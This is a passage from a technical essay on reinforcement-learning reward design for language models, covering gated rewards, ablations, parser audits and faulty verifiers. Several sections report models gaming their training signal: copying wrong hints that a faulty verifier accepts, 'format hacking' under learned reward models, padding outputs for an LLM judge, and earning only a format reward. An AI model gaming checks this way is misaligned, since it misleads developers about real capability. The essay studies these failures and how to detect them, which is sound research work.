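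The stability argument holds even without differentiability. With a hard threshold, one word can decide whether the whole auxiliary reward counts, which makes the updates noisier. However, Verma reports no direct comparison with a hard gate.

An experiment in *Magistral* suggests that graded credit has its own drawback. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps, rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed instead of requiring them to pass every test. Training went faster and discarded only a third as much data, because fewer groups had identical rewards. But performance on LiveCodeBench ended 2% lower. Mistral suspects that partial credit may reinforce incorrect programs. The experiment changed the correctness reward and had no gate on other rewards, so it is only indirect evidence about Verma's choice.

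### The ablations

Verma tested the design by changing one part at a time. Four of the comparisons concern the structure of the reward or of the training method:

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 only | Collapsed with excessive tool calls, stopped near step 600 |
| Plain sum without the gate | Survived, but did worse or declined |
| Constant gate | Worst of the four |
| Gate kept, clipping method removed | Survived, but progress zigzagged and multi-search questions suffered |

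Verma used the clipping method Clip-Cov to keep the policy's outputs varied. Verma rates the evidence from all four runs as strong but describes the outcomes without giving scores.

The second row is the most relevant to gates, and it partly conflicts with the log. Training on the plain sum collapsed at step 1,302 in the log but didn't collapse in the ablation. Verma therefore concludes that the gate makes training work better but isn't needed to prevent collapse. The clipping method may have prevented a collapse in the ablation, or the ablation may have ended too early to reach one. Either way, the logged collapse, with its overlong outputs, is weaker evidence for the gate than the loss of accuracy before it.

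The constant gate is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it multiplies the auxiliary score by the same number regardless of the F1 score, which makes the reward a weighted sum again. If so, two different weighted sums did worse than the gated reward, which would support the gate but would also make the third row another test of weights. Verma reads that row as a sign that when a penalty applies matters more than how strong it is.

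Training collapsed with F1 alone, so removing the auxiliary rewards was not a safe alternative in this setup. Verma's explanation is that several rewards push the policy in different directions and are unlikely to all stop differing between answers at the same time. A simpler explanation for the excessive tool calls is that nothing discouraged them once the cost penalty was gone. Verma's explanation is also weaker when rewards are gated than when they are summed, because a gate removes the auxiliary rewards in any group where every answer has an F1 of 0.

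Verma also planned to remove single components, but none of those runs was complete:

- The run without grounding ran out of memory near step 618. Verma considers grounding probably essential on the strength of what it showed until then.
- The run without the cost penalty paused near step 250.
- The run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

It is therefore unknown which of the gated components the agent needs.

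It is hard to credit the gate for the final agent's performance because other changes also improved it. According to Verma, the agent beats Search-R1 on its strongest benchmarks. But raising the limit to four turns had already improved accuracy on questions that need several searches by about 15 percentage points. Rewriting the description of the search tool added about one point on average, even without further training. Verma writes that these two fixes helped more than any change to the reward in that part of the project.

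The log also doesn't record how many questions were used to measure the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%, so the fall could be due to chance. Verma recalls an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. If each figure came from 36 independent questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, which is larger than the fall. With 500 questions each, it would be less than 3 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

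## When a gate blocks learning or pays for the wrong output

Early in training, Verma's search agent got about a quarter of its answers exactly right, so the gate opened often enough for the gated rewards to matter. On a harder task, a gate may almost never open. A gate can also stay shut on correct answers that the parser can't read, or open for wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

### When almost no answer is correct

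In a cold start, nearly every group contains only wrong outputs and so has zero advantage, because a correctness gate also withholds the style and explanation rewards. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the update then contains only the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which can undo what the policy has learned.

Sampling more outputs helps if the policy succeeds occasionally. At a solve rate of 1%, going from 8 outputs to 32 raises the chance of at least one correct output from 8% to 28%. Sampling more doesn't help if the policy keeps giving the same wrong answers. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), which uses GRPO to make models unlearn chosen facts, reports that raising the group size from 8 to 16 and 32 didn't fix stalled runs on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

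A supervised warm start shows the policy good solutions before reinforcement learning begins. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a single AIME problem with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: one unchanged, one fine-tuned on the correct solution, and one fine-tuned to avoid it. They then trained each version with a reward for the right answer only, or with partial credit for five intermediate results.

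| Starting model | Before | Right answer only | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Warm start | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Solution suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warm start used the solution to the test problem itself, so the 85.9% doesn't show how well the method works on new problems. The unlearning experiments provide broader evidence, because at 3 and 7 billion parameters, runs with a warm start learned while most runs without one didn't. *S-GRPO* (2026) instead proposes adding supervised signals during reinforcement learning, for specialized visual tasks in which a strict verifier rejects every attempt.

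A warm start doesn't change the reward, so it creates no new way to score without solving the problem, but it can teach the policy to use an existing one.

Partial credit raised the unchanged model to 92.2%, but conditions were ideal because Clay and colleagues could build an accurate scoring scheme around one known solution. The suppressed model's average reward under partial credit climbed to about 0.6, although it never reached the right answer. A smooth gate that used such a score could also give the model much of the style reward for wrong answers.

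Partial credit also has to differ between failed attempts. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested two methods that score a reasoning step by whether it changes the chance of finishing correctly. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found one, so every step scored zero and the model learned nothing. When stronger models finished the attempts instead, at least half the step scores became nonzero, but Qwen still solved nothing and its outputs often degenerated into repeated characters.

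*How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar limit. Reshaping the reward made GRPO perform much better on three question-answering datasets when the model had a suitable prompt, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model without one still started at exactly zero.

Prakash and Buvanesh had more success by changing the problems. They mixed in an equal number of smaller networks, with five branches of five nodes, and continued to reward only correct paths. The model then learned to solve the large networks as well. Two other kinds of easy network didn't help. With only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. With branches of only two nodes, it could look up the answer in the list of connections. In both cases the average reward leveled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half.

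Easier problems don't reward wrong answers, but they can reinforce a shortcut that works only on easy problems. They may also be necessary even after a warm start. *GanitLLM* (2026), which trains models on math in Bengali, compares plain GRPO with a version that adds a difficulty-based curriculum, both after supervised training. Plain GRPO eventually caught up on the easier of two benchmarks but stagnated on the harder one, while the curriculum version kept improving.

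A parse floor, the small reward for readable output, is useful when the policy fails because the parser can't find its answers. In *GHPO* (2025), for example, models often forgot to box their answers early in training, which made problems look harder than they were. The method therefore starts with 20 steps of plain GRPO so that the model can learn the format before the software starts estimating difficulty.

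The developer can withdraw the parse floor once most outputs parse. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a similar change. It rewarded Qwen3-4B-Instruct for each test a program passed during the first 100 steps, and afterward only for passing all of them. Performance improved faster and more steadily than with the all-or-nothing reward from the start. However, the evidence is one pair of training curves, and a reward for each passed test is much more informative than a reward for parsing. While a parse floor is in place, the policy can learn to earn only that reward. Verma describes the typical result as a format reward of 1.0 and an accuracy of zero.

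Lowering the gate's threshold also lets more outputs through, but in Sun and colleagues' ablation lower thresholds led to collapse more often.

Easier problems and a warm start are therefore safer to try first. Partial credit, parse floors and lower thresholds all reward some failed outputs, so they make most sense when the work they reward is hard to fake and needed for a correct answer.

### Correct answers that the parser can't read

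A policy can also look incapable because it puts correct answers in the wrong place. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of tasks with different reward systems. They instructed the models to put the final answer after four hash signs for GSM8K and in a box for the harder MATH problems. Three models trained on scores from learned reward models ended up putting every answer in a box.

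| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 19.8% |
| SkyLlama reward model | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| SeedX reward model | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| SkyQwen reward model | 0.0% | 67.0% |
| Matching the reference answer | 95.3% | 53.8% |

A model that solves 72.6% of the MATH problems can almost certainly do grade-school arithmetic, so the zeros reflect the format of its answers rather than its math ability. Feng and colleagues call this format hacking. They don't show that the box earned a higher reward, though, so the reward models may have scored answers the same with or without it.

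The zeros come from the final evaluation, and none of these three models trained with a parse gate. A gate that required the hash signs would have discouraged boxed answers as long as some outputs still followed the instructions. The last row is consistent with this, since matching the reference answer raised GSM8K accuracy to 95.3%. But if a policy already boxes every answer, the same gate gives every output zero, and the policy has no correctly formatted output to learn from. A strict parser can then cause a cold start even in a policy that solves most of the problems.

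A parser can also distort a comparison without producing zeros. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) used a language model to write 50 reward functions, then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with various combinations of them. Its strict parser reads only the text between solution tags, while its flexible parser looks for a number elsewhere if the strict one finds nothing. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and recall.

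| Added rewards | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy | Unreadable to the strict parser | Correct among readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five (best combination) | 0.660 | 0.673 | 8% | 72% |
| Three | 0.585 | 0.677 | 19% | 72% |

Switching from the strict parser to a more lenient one barely changes the best combination's score, but it adds 0.092 to the smaller combination's score and erases the difference between them. Ahmadi and colleagues report that the smaller combination is significantly worse, which is true of the strict score. That score is appropriate if other software will read the tags, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know which rewards improve mathematical reasoning.

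A flexible parser makes mistakes too, as the earlier comparison of extraction rules showed, so replacing the strict one isn't automatically an improvement. A developer can audit the parser before training:

1. Sample a few hundred outputs from the untrained policy, with the same prompts, sampling settings and length limit as in training.
2. Run a strict and a flexible parser on them, and read every output on which they disagree.
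3. Read a random sample of the outputs on which they agree, because both can be wrong.
4. Test the parser and verifier on constructed cases: 1/2 when the reference is 0.5, 12.0 when it is 12, an empty box, two boxes, and a wrong answer with the right number in the working.
5. Count the outputs that reach the length limit before they give an answer.

If a parsing error affects 2% of outputs, a sample of 200 will contain at least one example with a probability of 98%.

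Verma's projects show why the audit should include the length check. In a first run on an arithmetic game, every output hit the length limit, so the policy could not succeed. In a later evaluation, the model used up its 512 tokens on reasoning, and the parser fell back on a number from the middle of that reasoning. After Verma raised the limit, turned off the long reasoning and accepted only boxed answers, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 200 problems.

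Verma recommends putting the answer in a fixed place, not guessing when it is missing, and comparing answers by value instead of by text. These defaults are sensible, but they also need an audit. Verma's extraction code rejects any output with more than one box, so a correct solution that also boxes an intermediate result would earn nothing. If the audit finds many correct answers in one other format, the developer can add that format to the parser without accepting just any number, or give the model a short round of supervised training on the required format.

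### Wrong answers that the verifier accepts

A gate is only as reliable as its check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a task with a deliberately faulty verifier. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits. For example, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, then 112122 becomes 212112211212. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt also includes an incorrect hint whose last two digits are right, so a model can pass by copying it.

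Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. The N20 mixture had 40% correct solutions, 40% copied hints and 20% rejected answers, and the N40 mixture had 30%, 30% and 40%. GRPO then ran for 20 rounds, each with two prompts and eight outputs per prompt. The table gives averages over five seeds.

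| Mixture | Accepted | Correct | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| N20 | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% | 61.2% → 99.5% |
| N40 | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% | 56.2% → 97.8% |

All five N40 runs changed in the same direction. Solving the problem and copying the hint earned the same reward, and the starting policy already copied more often than it solved. Copying is probably also easier to do without a mistake. The experiment had no style reward, but gating one on this verifier would not have protected against copying. In the formula c(1 + ws), c is the verifier's output, so a well-presented copy of the hint would earn the full bonus.

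In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Correctness rose throughout training when the share was 10% and fell throughout when it was 50%. At 30%, it rose at first and then fell, so an early improvement in real accuracy doesn't prove that a verifier is safe to train on.

The researchers put the loophole in every prompt and taught the model to use it, so the result shows how much damage a faulty verifier can do, not how often such damage occurs. It also shows how a model can learn bad behavior from demonstrations, which reinforcement learning then amplifies.

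More feedback from the same verifier can't solve the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that without another source of information about correctness, the training record looks the same whether all accepted answers are right or some are wrong. A person who reads the outputs or a more thorough set of tests provides that information.

Their remedy is to audit a random share of the accepted outputs. It uses the errors found to estimate which changes to the model would make accepted errors more likely, then pushes training the other way while trying to keep the overall acceptance rate unchanged. After training, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted output was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were. A run produced only 320 outputs, so auditing a quarter of the accepted ones took at most about 80 labels. These labels were free and always right because a program could compute the answer.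 Labels from people would cost more and contain errors.

### Flaws that remain with a perfect verifier

Even if the verifier makes no mistakes, the policy can exploit a learned judge of style or explanation on correct answers. When Feng and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge for all tasks, Qwen3-8B's outputs became more than twice as long on average as those of a model trained on rewards chosen by hand for each task. That judge had no correctness gate, but a gate would leave the same incentive on correct outputs, so the judge's score needs a cap, as step rewards do. Regularly scoring a sample of outputs with a different judge can reveal the problem.

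A correctness gate also leaves the explanations of wrong answers untrained. Clear notation and tidy layout probably carry over from correct answers to wrong ones, since the policy often can't distinguish the two. But the policy gets no reward for marking a step as uncertain when that step turns out to be wrong, or for laying out its work so that a reader can find the error. A small, capped reward outside the gate could encourage both, but it would again give wrong answers some reward.

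### Measurements that tell the failures apart

A low total reward can mean that the policy can't solve the problems or that the parser can't read its solutions, and a high one can come from correct answers or from incorrect output that the verifier accepts. The table shows the typical pattern of each failure.

| Measurement | Cold start | Parser too strict | Faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that parse | Often high | Low | High |
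| Share that the verifier accepts | Near zero | Low | High or rising |
| Strict and flexible parsers disagree | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Correctness by an independent check | Near zero | Well above the accepted share | Well below the accepted share |

Logging each reward component separately, before any gate multiplies it, reveals these patterns. In Ahmadi and colleagues' worst run, about 99% of outputs contained a readable answer but only 2.4% were correct, so tracking readability alone would have hidden the failure. One of that run's reward functions penalized outputs whether or not they were correct, and the researchers blame such penalties for the collapse.

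The share of groups in which every output has the same reward is also worth logging. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems, about 70% of the steps had zero reward, and the model learned nothing from them. Verma almost stopped the run before noticing that the remaining steps averaged 0.48. The overall average was low because the set mixed problems the model couldn't solve with problems it could learn from, so the solution is to select different problems rather than change the reward.

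Held-out accuracy reveals a faulty verifier only if a different grader scores the outputs. In the digit task, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on unseen test prompts. Evaluation settings also have to be the same for every model in a comparison. For the same trained model, Verma measured a gain of 16.7 percentage points on AIME 2024 with long reasoning turned off and a loss of 23.6 points with it turned on.

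An independent check can start small, but it has to continue during training. If 50 randomly chosen accepted outputs are all correct, the error rate among all accepted outputs could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The error rate can also change quickly. In the N40 runs, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56% to 98% within 20 rounds.
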